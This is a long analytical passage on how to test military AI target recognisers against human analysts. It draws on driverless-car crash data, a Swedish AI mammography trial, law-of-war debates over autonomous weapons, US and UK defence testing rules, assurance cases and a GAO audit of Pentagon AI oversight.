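A system with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. If analysts make 1,000 decisions and get 10% wrong, they make 100 errors. A system with half their error rate that makes 10,000 decisions makes 500. With the tenfold rise in daily strikes reported from the Iran campaign, US forces would have needed a tenth of the previous error rate to keep the number of mistaken strikes per day the same.

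Defenders of the comparative criterion can object that additional strikes may reduce total harm, even though the number of mistakes rises, if they shorten a war or replace less discriminate attacks. This argument is reasonable when the new strikes do replace other attacks, but strikes that are simply additional each add to the expected number of mistakes, however accurate the system is.

A cap on total harm, such as a maximum expected number of wrong strikes per week, would force an army to consider how many decisions the system will support. The army would have to forecast that number and investigate strikes afterwards to check the result, because a laboratory error rate provides neither the forecast nor the check.

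### Driverless cars against human drivers

Crash statistics for driverless cars are the largest public comparison of a learned system with people. *Safety Impact*, a web page from the American robotaxi company Waymo, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, and the reduction for serious injuries is 95%.

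The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference is too large for chance to explain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, a more demanding baseline.

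The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the measure, the place and the type of crash. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there over a longer period and against a differently adjusted baseline. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, though from a small sample. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but that other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often.

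Even counting crashes is difficult. Driverless-car companies must report minor incidents to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers had to read the companies' reports and judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate it uses for comparison, to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, but 841 is an estimate rather than a minimum, and without the adjustment it would be about 510.

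Another difficulty, described by Jang (2026) in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, is that injury rates depend on whether anyone is in the car. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless-car crashes and 66% of the human ones, but about half the driverless cars were empty. Among those with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%, which is a good defence of its own overall result. Jang also cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which cars with automated driving or driver assistance had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched conditions, but about five times as many at dawn and dusk. This suggests that the ranking can reverse on the road.

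Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and covers five cities with no appreciable snow. It also pools results from many versions of the software. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated in 2016, but it says this is not yet enough to compare deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

### The debate over a positive risk balance

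In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. This standard is stricter than non-inferiority, which allows slightly more harm. Some supporters of early deployment think even a small improvement is enough. A 2017 RAND report popularised the idea of releasing cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

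Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They imagine cars that halve road deaths, but all the remaining victims are children getting on or off school buses. They expect the public to reject this, and they cite a European Commission report which recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Their argument supports setting a risk limit for each group, and Waymo's published results suggest that such limits can be checked. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Checking the limits for smaller groups, such as children near school buses, would require far more data.

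Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose new cars have automatic emergency braking and most older ones don't. An automated car could then beat the average human driver because of its brakes, even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. A recogniser could likewise beat analysts if it used a new thermal camera while they worked with old video. Testers should give the recogniser and the analysts the same images, or report the result as that of the camera and software combined.

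The debate also concerns the volume of driving. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%. This understates Waymo's case, because at a fifth of the human crash rate, total crashes would fall unless Waymo drove at least five miles for every human mile it replaced. But any Waymo trip that replaces no human driving adds to the expected number of crashes.

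Waymo uses a safety case and its own acceptance criteria to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The crash comparison serves as a later check, because Waymo had to put cars on public roads to collect the miles behind it.

### AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is closer to what an army would want, because researchers fixed the margin in advance and assigned cases at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result. The researchers divided 105,934 women between standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, and screening in which software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

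The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20. The AI group passed, but by a standard approximation it would have failed with two more interval cancers among its roughly 53,000 women. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the 12% lower rate does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

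Gommers and colleagues also reported the two types of error separately. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which is a reason to accept a method whose results are merely no worse.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the original X-rays of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in hindsight. If the Swedish cases were similar, a 20% rise in interval cancers could have meant about 64% more visible cancers missed. The higher detection rate in the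 AI group makes this unlikely, but the 20% margin was less strict than it looks.

The result is also specific to one software version and one way of working. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Radiologists made the decisions throughout the trial, so it provides evidence for having them use the software but not for replacing them with it.

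### What armed forces lack

Researchers in both civilian fields can count how often an error could have happened. Waymo publishes its mileage, and the Swedish researchers knew how many women they had screened. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish their mileage. Armies usually can't calculate error rates for soldiers either, because they don't count the times soldiers correctly held fire.

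Errors are easier to discover in civilian life than in war. A missed tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it, and investigators can examine a crashed car the same day. Civilian researchers also have routine records of human performance, such as police reports covering 222 billion miles of driving, and outsiders can check their results.

A military trial may also have less time than a medical one, because an opponent can change its appearance to evade a particular program and tumours do not. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. An opponent may adapt before a trial of that length is half finished.

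Armies can copy some of these methods in exercises. If testers place the vehicles themselves, they can count every miss. They can also randomly assign flights to analysts with and without the recogniser, as the Swedish researchers randomly assigned women. The sample can be smaller than in Sweden, where fewer than two women in 1,000 had the outcome that mattered. For common errors, a few thousand independent images may be enough, if the army can afford several hundred flights. Such a trial would measure performance only against the camouflage and dummies the testers thought to use.

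## Legal and ethical arguments about a human standard

If a recogniser passes a well-designed non-inferiority test against an army's analysts, the army still has to decide what follows from the result. It could treat passing as sufficient and approve any system that does no worse than its analysts. It could treat passing as necessary, rejecting any system that does worse but also setting further conditions. Or it could weigh the result with everything else it knows.

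Most of the literature on this choice concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A recogniser that only advises an analyst leaves the decision to a person, which weakens some of the arguments and strengthens others.

### The rules for each attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three relevant rules. Distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions, in Article 57, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

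Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify is also customary law, so it binds states that are not party to the treaty, such as the United States.

### The case for a human standard

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued from the late 2000s that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not claim they would be perfect. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target, and it doesn't act out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.

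The fullest recent version comes from the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. His argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers often misjudge targets, because bias, fatigue, fear and anger distort their decisions, especially in danger.
2. Distinction usually depends on what an observer can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and not on what someone intends.
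3. Machines will eventually recognise these signs at least as reliably as soldiers.
4. The relevant standard is how well human soldiers comply with the law.
5. An army may therefore use a machine that meets this standard, and must use it if doing so would reduce harm to civilians.

If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, anyone who opposes using it has to explain why preserving a human decision is worth the additional deaths. Even some critics take this argument seriously. Heller quotes three philosophers who accept that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur and a prominent critic, wrote that there could be an obligation to use robots if they complied with the law better than people.

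The first step has good support. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US forces in Afghanistan, although that figure is not an error rate.

The second step holds in many ordinary cases. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and one who clearly surrenders is protected even if his opponents suspect a trick. But Heller concedes some exceptions. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother's words don't make clear that it is a game, Heller accepts that a person would be better than a machine at recognising play.

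The third step is a prediction, and Heller's evidence for it is weak. He cites a program that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, which is about as accurate as people are. He also cites a security product that recognises some weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield. In the ATRNet-STAR radar experiments, one network's accuracy fell from 96% to 16.5% when the scene changed.

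The fourth step does not specify which human sets the standard. Heller says that most critics who argue from consequences accept this step, but two of those he cites, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, refer to "a competent and conscientious human soldier". According to Heller's first step, many real soldiers fall short of that description. A machine could therefore match the average soldier and still fail to meet these two critics' standard.

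### Good averages and single attacks

An error rate describes many decisions together, but the law applies to each attack separately. Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Knowing that rocket launchers in general are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges likewise refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones they hit and looked at specific incidents instead.

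The duty concerns attackers' conduct as well as the outcome of the attack. A crew that fires at every vehicle on a road full of tanks, without verifying any of its targets, may hit very few civilians. Another crew may hit a civilian lorry despite taking every feasible precaution, and may have broken no rule. Counting errors would wrongly rank the first crew above the second.

States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because how much certainty is needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

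A system that beats a human baseline may still fail to meet any of these thresholds. Suppose 1% of vehicles are targets. A recogniser finds 95% of them and raises a false alarm at 2% of other vehicles, while analysts find 85% and raise a false alarm at 3%. The recogniser is better on both measures, and 32% of its alarms are right, compared with 22% of the analysts', but an attack based on its alarm alone would still fail Norway's test. Targets would have to make up more than about 2% of vehicles before the recogniser's alarm was more likely right than wrong, and about 29% before it was right 95% of the time.

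Defenders of testing can reply that the reliability of one identification, whether by a person or a machine, can only be judged from the record of similar ones. Sari adds that Article 57 does not reserve every part of verification for humans. If a system holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level, it applies the legal rule that an attacker in doubt should presume civilian status.

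This works only if the system's confidence reliably indicates how likely it is to be right, which was not the case for the US Air Force's experimental missile finder. Testers would need to check how often the system is right at each level of confidence it reports, under the conditions in which it will be used.

The reply gives good reason to use error rates as evidence, but not to compare them with people's. If the law requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, that requirement stays the same whether or not the army's soldiers usually meet it.

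### Proportionality

Recognition scores are even less useful for judging proportionality. A recogniser may identify a tank correctly, but the attacker still has to estimate how many civilians are nearby, what destroying the tank would achieve, and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Heller accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, but argues that people also assess it badly, that some weapons operate where there are hardly any civilians, and that a more precise weapon makes the judgement easier. He suggests that an attack on a military leader by a tiny drone carrying three grams of explosive would always be proportionate because the expected civilian harm would be zero, though this assumes the drone has found the right person.

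Sari points out that nobody can assess proportionality until a specific target is known. If a weapon finds its own target after launch, an army has three options. It can have the weapon send back enough information for a person to decide, which slows the attack. It can leave the judgement to the machine, which Sari considers beyond current technology. Or it can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which limits its usefulness. Only the last option depends mainly on recognition, and the error rate that matters for it is how often the weapon fails to notice civilians.

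### Whether humans and machines are rivals

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies to Heller that it is a mistake to set humans against autonomous weapons. Armed forces mostly plan to use people and machines together. People label the training data and define what counts as a target, and the machine's output then influences what operators and commanders decide. A wrong strike can therefore have several linked causes, which makes it hard to classify as either human or machine error.

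Bo cites reporting by the magazine +972 on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as potential targets. One source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. If Lavender marked the wrong person and an officer approved the strike, it would be unclear how to count the mistake in a comparison of machine errors with human errors.

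She also notes that current targeting systems can treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that someone is a combatant. A program could match people to such a profile without error even if the profile were wrong.

The best reply is to compare whole ways of working, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did. An army could compare its present targeting team with the same team plus a recogniser, and count every wrong identification that gets through, whether a person or the recogniser caused it. Bo's objection is convincing against testing a recogniser and an analyst separately and then predicting how they will perform together, but much weaker against a trial of complete teams. Such a trial examines how people and machines work together and with what consequences, which she considers the more relevant question.

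This reply does not refute two of her other points: that states have not agreed how many errors are too many, and that secrecy means few statistics are available on human errors in targeting. Exercises can supply a human baseline for some tasks, but they can't establish what error rate is acceptable.

She also argues that recognising an object correctly is not the same as complying with the law. A recogniser that labels a T-72 correctly gets full marks even if the crew has climbed out with raised hands. Testers can include surrendering crews, since surrender can be visible on camera. But they would have to score whether the team's decision was lawful, not whether its label was right, and lawyers may disagree about which decisions are lawful.

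Heller and Bo also disagree about who is responsible for mistakes. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank usually commits no war crime, so Heller thinks machines create a problem only if they widen this gap in accountability. Bo doesn't accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She fears that courts will blame the nearest operator, as has happened to pilots after accidents with automated aircraft, even when designers and commanders had more control. Comparing error rates can't resolve this disagreement, but the disagreement suggests that approval should require the army to record who set the threshold, who approved the system for the conditions and who had time to check its output.

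### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants limits that don't depend on average accuracy. According to Sari, the ICRC's 2026 position calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to attack people directly. It wants to restrict the types of target, area, duration and situations of use for other autonomous weapons.

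Predictability is separate from accuracy. Suppose two recognisers each get 5% of images wrong, but one makes nearly all its mistakes over snow while the other's mistakes follow no known pattern. A commander can avoid most of the first recogniser's errors by not using it over snow, but has no similar way to avoid the other's errors. Soldiers are unpredictable too, and can't always explain their decisions, but copies of one model can all fail together, which is a good reason to demand more predictability from the machine than from any one soldier.

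The proposed ban on attacking people rests instead on ethical objections. The ICRC holds that ethics requires human agency and intention in decisions to use force, and many critics add that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Heller answers that the same complaint would apply to high-altitude bombing, and that soldiers often kill in slow and painful ways. A victim might also prefer the more accurate killer. But he admits that there is no way to rebut someone who believes that avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. For a person with that belief, even a perfect test score would not justify approving the weapon. The ban would not cover a weapon that attacks only vehicles, although such a weapon would also kill the people inside them.

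The ICRC also says that people cannot hand legal decisions to machines, so anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari objects that this is impossible for a weapon that finds its own target, because there is no specific target to assess at activation. He argues that the ICRC's principle would therefore make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. The ICRC's position is more workable than this suggests if the weapon's use is tightly limited. For example, someone who sends a weapon over a small area of open sea for ten minutes can foresee nearly everything it might hit.

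Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, agrees with Sari that Article 57 requires an assessment but does not require a human to make it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon by hand. States have not settled the question. Their negotiating text of June 2026 calls for human judgement and control, but Sari complains that it does not specify which tasks a machine may perform.

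In Sari's own view, the law requires a comparison between people and the machine. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. If the attacker would lose nearly all the military advantage by waiting for them, the duty may not require it. The comparison applies to a particular attack, with the people, sensors and time available, so an average from an earlier trial can inform it but can't replace it.

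### A low human standard

If people are bad at a task, as the observers were at identifying people in drone video, a machine can match them and still make many errors that its developers could have prevented.

Jensen argues that the legal standard for weapons that use machine learning should be the "best application possible", not the best that is humanly possible. Suppose analysts get 10% of identifications wrong and a recogniser gets 8% wrong. If the drone takes another 30 seconds for a second look from a different angle, the recogniser's error rate falls to 3%. The recogniser would pass a comparison with the analysts without the second look, but the duty to do everything feasible would require that look whenever the attacker could spare the 30 seconds.

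Supporters of the human standard have a strong reply. While an army waits for the best possible system, its soldiers will keep getting 10% wrong, and no test can show that a better system is impossible. This is a reason to use the 8% system now if it is the best one available, but not to skip the second look, which is also available. An army can take both arguments into account by comparing a proposed system with every practical alternative, including a cheaper improvement to the system, and by raising the baseline whenever its current practice improves.

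### What an Article 36 review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether the weapon is by nature indiscriminate, which means that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

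The test under the article is whether the weapon can be directed at a military objective, not whether it is better than a person. An artillery shell can't recognise anything, but it can be lawful because a crew can aim it at a target that someone has verified. A system that outperforms soldiers could still fail if neither it nor they could reliably direct an attack at a military objective. Outperforming people is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the review.

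Reviewers can still use an error rate to assess a weapon that chooses its own targets. False alarms matter most, because missing half the tanks makes a weapon ineffective but not unlawful. Reviewers also need to know how common targets will be, because precision depends on it. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and there is no agreed answer. Human error rates under the same conditions can help reviewers judge whether a weapon's rate is unusual, but they don't set the legal limit.

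The words "in some or all circumstances" suit a recogniser that performs well in some conditions and badly in others. If the example recogniser guided a weapon, reviewers could find that its 2% error rate in clear weather supported limited use there, but that a 30% error rate from a single snow flight did not support use over snow. They would also have to examine what the system had learned to look for. Sari contrasts a weapon that homes in on hostile radar signals with one that recognises targets by learned visual features. The radar signal itself makes the target a military objective, while visual features are only a substitute for the legally relevant facts. If the system can change those features by itself, it is unclear whether it is applying the definition of a target that people approved or making a new one. Retraining also makes it unclear whether an earlier review still covers the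 system.

A favourable review permits the use of a weapon but doesn't make any later attack lawful, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to each attack.

A tool that only advises doesn't apply force, so it is less clear that Article 36 covers it. But the article also covers a "means or method of warfare", which might include software that plays a central part in choosing targets. An army that is unsure could review the tool and the procedure for using it anyway.

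### Three roles for a comparison

The arguments bear differently on whether a human comparison should be sufficient for approval, necessary for it or merely relevant:

| Argument | Effect on the role of a comparison | Tools that only advise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors would spare lives | Makes it relevant; makes it sufficient only if every objection fails | Applies if the team with the tool makes fewer errors |
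| The law sets duties for each attack | Rules out sufficient | Weaker if a person has the time and information to verify |
| People and machines work together | Rules out relying on separate scores, in any role | Stronger, because the tool works only through people |
| The ICRC's limits | Rule out sufficient for the weapons they cover | The bans don't apply, but the ICRC wants such tools to leave people able to make legal judgements |
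| A human standard may be too low | Rules out sufficient | Applies equally |

The right-hand column depends on the person having a real chance to disagree. Bo thinks the potential for error can be greater with fast advisory systems than with autonomous weapons, because advisory systems produce so many targets and people approve them so quickly. If an officer has 20 seconds to decide and no independent information, the arguments about autonomous weapons apply almost unchanged to the advisory tool.

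It is harder to decide whether a comparison with people should be necessary than whether it should be sufficient. Sari's reading of Article 57 supports making it necessary wherever people have time to do the job better. But some weapons act faster than people can, such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American ships have used against incoming missiles since 1980. It searches for targets and fires without an operator's input during the engagement. A person with several minutes might classify a radar track more accurately, but the missile would hit the ship before they finished. For such weapons, the requirement makes sense only if the people in the comparison get the same few seconds as the system.

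Requiring an advisory tool to match a person on its own would exclude some useful tools. Suppose analysts miss 12 of 100 launchers, and a recogniser misses 30 but finds six of the 12 that the analysts missed. The recogniser would fail this requirement, but together they could miss as few as six, provided the analysts accept its correct alarms and aren't distracted by its false ones. An army should therefore require, at a minimum, that analysts do no worse with the tool than without it.

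## Official rules, audits and assurance cases

Official rules could require a comparison with human analysts. The US Department of Defense has published detailed rules for testing AI systems, but they mainly describe the evidence testers should collect. Each programme decides how good the results have to be.

### What the American test manual requires

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for the operational testing of AI systems, mainly those that use supervised learning. It divides the data into four sets:

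| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Yes |
| Independent test | Measuring performance under operational conditions | No |

The validation set comes from the same population as the training data, and the test set may too. The independent test set has to represent real operations, so it includes both familiar and new kinds of example (the new ones are called out-of-distribution samples), and it should grow over time. Because the manual doesn't specify the share of new examples, testers can raise or lower the average score by changing that share. They should therefore report separate scores for familiar and new examples.

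The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. A literal reading would still allow testers to split neighbouring frames of one drone video between training and testing, so they should treat a whole flight as one instance.

Test organisations must also define what counts as an adequate test, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. One measures how varied the test is by comparing the test data with the training data. The other checks whether combinations of features that occur in operations also occur in the data. The second would have shown that the example recogniser's test set has no images of rain and none of launchers on snow. The first is less informative by itself, because pictures of ships would differ greatly from the training images but would not help to test a vehicle recogniser.

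The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected, which nobody had checked for the Patriot crews. Programmes need a plan for monitoring the system in service, criteria for retesting it, and a way to detect drift, meaning a change in the incoming data over time. A drift detector that compares only images would miss a change such as an army starting to use captured tanks, because the images would look the same.

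The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature.

### Whether the rules set a human standard

Manual 5000.101 calls for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but the values a model must reach come from the programme's own requirements. The manual does not require models to match human performance.

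The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems focuses on why test results are hard to generalise, partly because developers change these systems so quickly. Its main recommendations, which do not include a human threshold, are to involve testers early, write testable requirements, use mathematical proofs alongside physical tests, and let test results influence how the force plans to use the system.

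The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closest to setting human performance as the standard. It recommends "meeting or exceeding human performance baselines" as a way to show that autonomous systems are effective. But it gives no number or margin, and it is not a directive. It also warns that relevant human standards may not exist and that some need expert interpretation. Its scope excludes decision aids that don't act physically, so the recommendation would apply to a recogniser inside a drone that steers itself towards targets, but not to the same recogniser if it only showed its labels to an analyst.

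The guidebook draws its baselines from training and proficiency standards and from measurements of how well people carry out the tasks. Testing against a standard alone takes fewer images, because the pass mark is fixed and testers don't have to measure a group of analysts. With the power and two-point margin used earlier, testing a recogniser against a fixed 10% error rate takes about 1,800 independent images, instead of 3,500 each for the recogniser and the analysts when they see different images. But a pass mark can differ from people's actual performance. If soldiers qualify by naming 90% of vehicles in clear photographs, matching that mark doesn't show how the system or the soldiers would do in fog.

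The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and further testing after changes to a system. It does not set a human error rate for a weapon to match. A system that makes fewer errors than soldiers could still fail the requirement for human judgment if it leaves commanders too little control over the weapon.

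Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, puts more weight on responsibility than the American approach does. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, into requirements for the people who develop and use it. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers to oversee this work. An army could combine the two approaches by making a named officer responsible for acting on evidence from an independent test set.

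### Building an assurance case

Whoever approves a system has to explain why its test results justify using it, and an assurance case puts that reasoning in writing. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, define it in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. In their framework, the main claim for any system is that it will do its job within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers then break this into narrower claims that tests can support.

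Suppose the army proposes to use the example recogniser only in clear weather, to label vehicles for analysts who then check the labels. The case for one of the narrower claims might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The recogniser labels fewer than 8% of vehicle images wrongly |
| Operating envelope | Clear weather, the present camera and software version, and terrain like that of the test flights |
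| Evidence | 11 errors on 540 images from nine clear-weather flights that the developers had never seen |
| Assumptions | The answer key is right, future flights resemble these nine, and results within a flight have a correlation below 0.1 |
| Doubts | Nine flights are few, and none of them included dummy vehicles |
| Withdrawal | Approval ends if the software or camera changes, or after six errors in a sample from 100 new flights |

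The measured error rate is 2.0%, but whether the evidence supports the claim depends on the assumed correlation. With a correlation of 0.05, the upper end of the 95% interval is 6.0%, which is low enough to support the claim, but with 0.2 it is about 12%, which is too high. Excluding snow therefore isn't enough to justify approval. The army could largely resolve this uncertainty by flying more often. The same number of errors on 540 images from 90 flights, six from each, would give an upper end of 4.5% even with a correlation of 0.2.

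The withdrawal rule also needs a calculation. After approval, inspectors would pick one image at random from each new flight and find out what it really showed. If the recogniser's error rate stayed at 2%, they would find six or more errors, enough to trigger the rule, in fewer than one in 50 samples of 100 flights. If the rate had risen to 8%, they would find that many about 82% of the time. If it had jumped to 30%, they would find the sixth error after about 20 flights on average, so the army could act long before the hundredth.

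This claim covers only the recogniser's labels. A complete case would also need to show that analysts make no more errors with the tool than without it, and the test flights provide no evidence about that.

Kapusta and colleagues want one assurance case to connect reviews that usually happen separately. In their example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither examines whether a deliberately misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. They also want approval to depend on continued checks, because a system's performance is likely to change after it enters service.

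The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends assurance cases, but warns that they take a lot of work to maintain and that overall confidence in a case is hard to calculate. High confidence in each part can make the whole case seem stronger than it is. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

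### Cases that defend a decision already made

People who write an assurance case start with the claim they want to establish, so they may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this bias. If officials have already decided to use a system, the case can become a justification for that decision.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades. Their work became a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers in the design.

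In the assurance case for the example recogniser, an official who wanted to approve the system could likewise assume a correlation of 0.05, while one who opposed it could assume 0.2. Nine flights are too few to rule out either value. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them give only the appearance of assurance.

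The army also excluded snow after seeing poor results in it. This restriction is legitimate because a commander can check for snow before a flight. Excluding a clear-weather flight because it went badly would be legitimate only if the army could say beforehand which future flights would resemble it. Even after excluding only snow, the army should run a new test on further clear-weather flights, because it chose the envelope after seeing the results.

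An army can reduce the bias by fixing the claim, the error limit and the assumed correlation before it sees the results. The guidebook on autonomous systems suggests recording "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. People with no stake in approval should look for defeaters and ask which results would have led the army to reject the system. If no result would have done so, the assurance case had no influence on the decision. But officials who write nothing down are open to the same bias, and outsiders have less to check.

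### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy of "Responsible AI". The policy began with ethical principles adopted in 2020, followed by six tenets in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. The Pentagon's AI office provides guidance, but the armed services and defence agencies have to put it into practice.

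GAO surveyed ten of these organisations, each about one AI project. The department had reported 378 projects by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will the system's outputs be continuously monitored after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
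| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

GAO cautions that no one can tell from ten projects how common these answers are across the department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says some of the projects were at an early stage. She explains in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The four organisations without matching requirements were therefore departing from guidance but not necessarily breaking a rule.

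Finding risks is part of a tester's job, so the four offices that had found none may deserve more attention than the six that had found some. The answers on monitoring are more worrying than those on risk, because a force that approves a system after a small test must be able to notice problems later. The withdrawal rule in the example assurance case, for instance, would be useless if nobody collected the new images.

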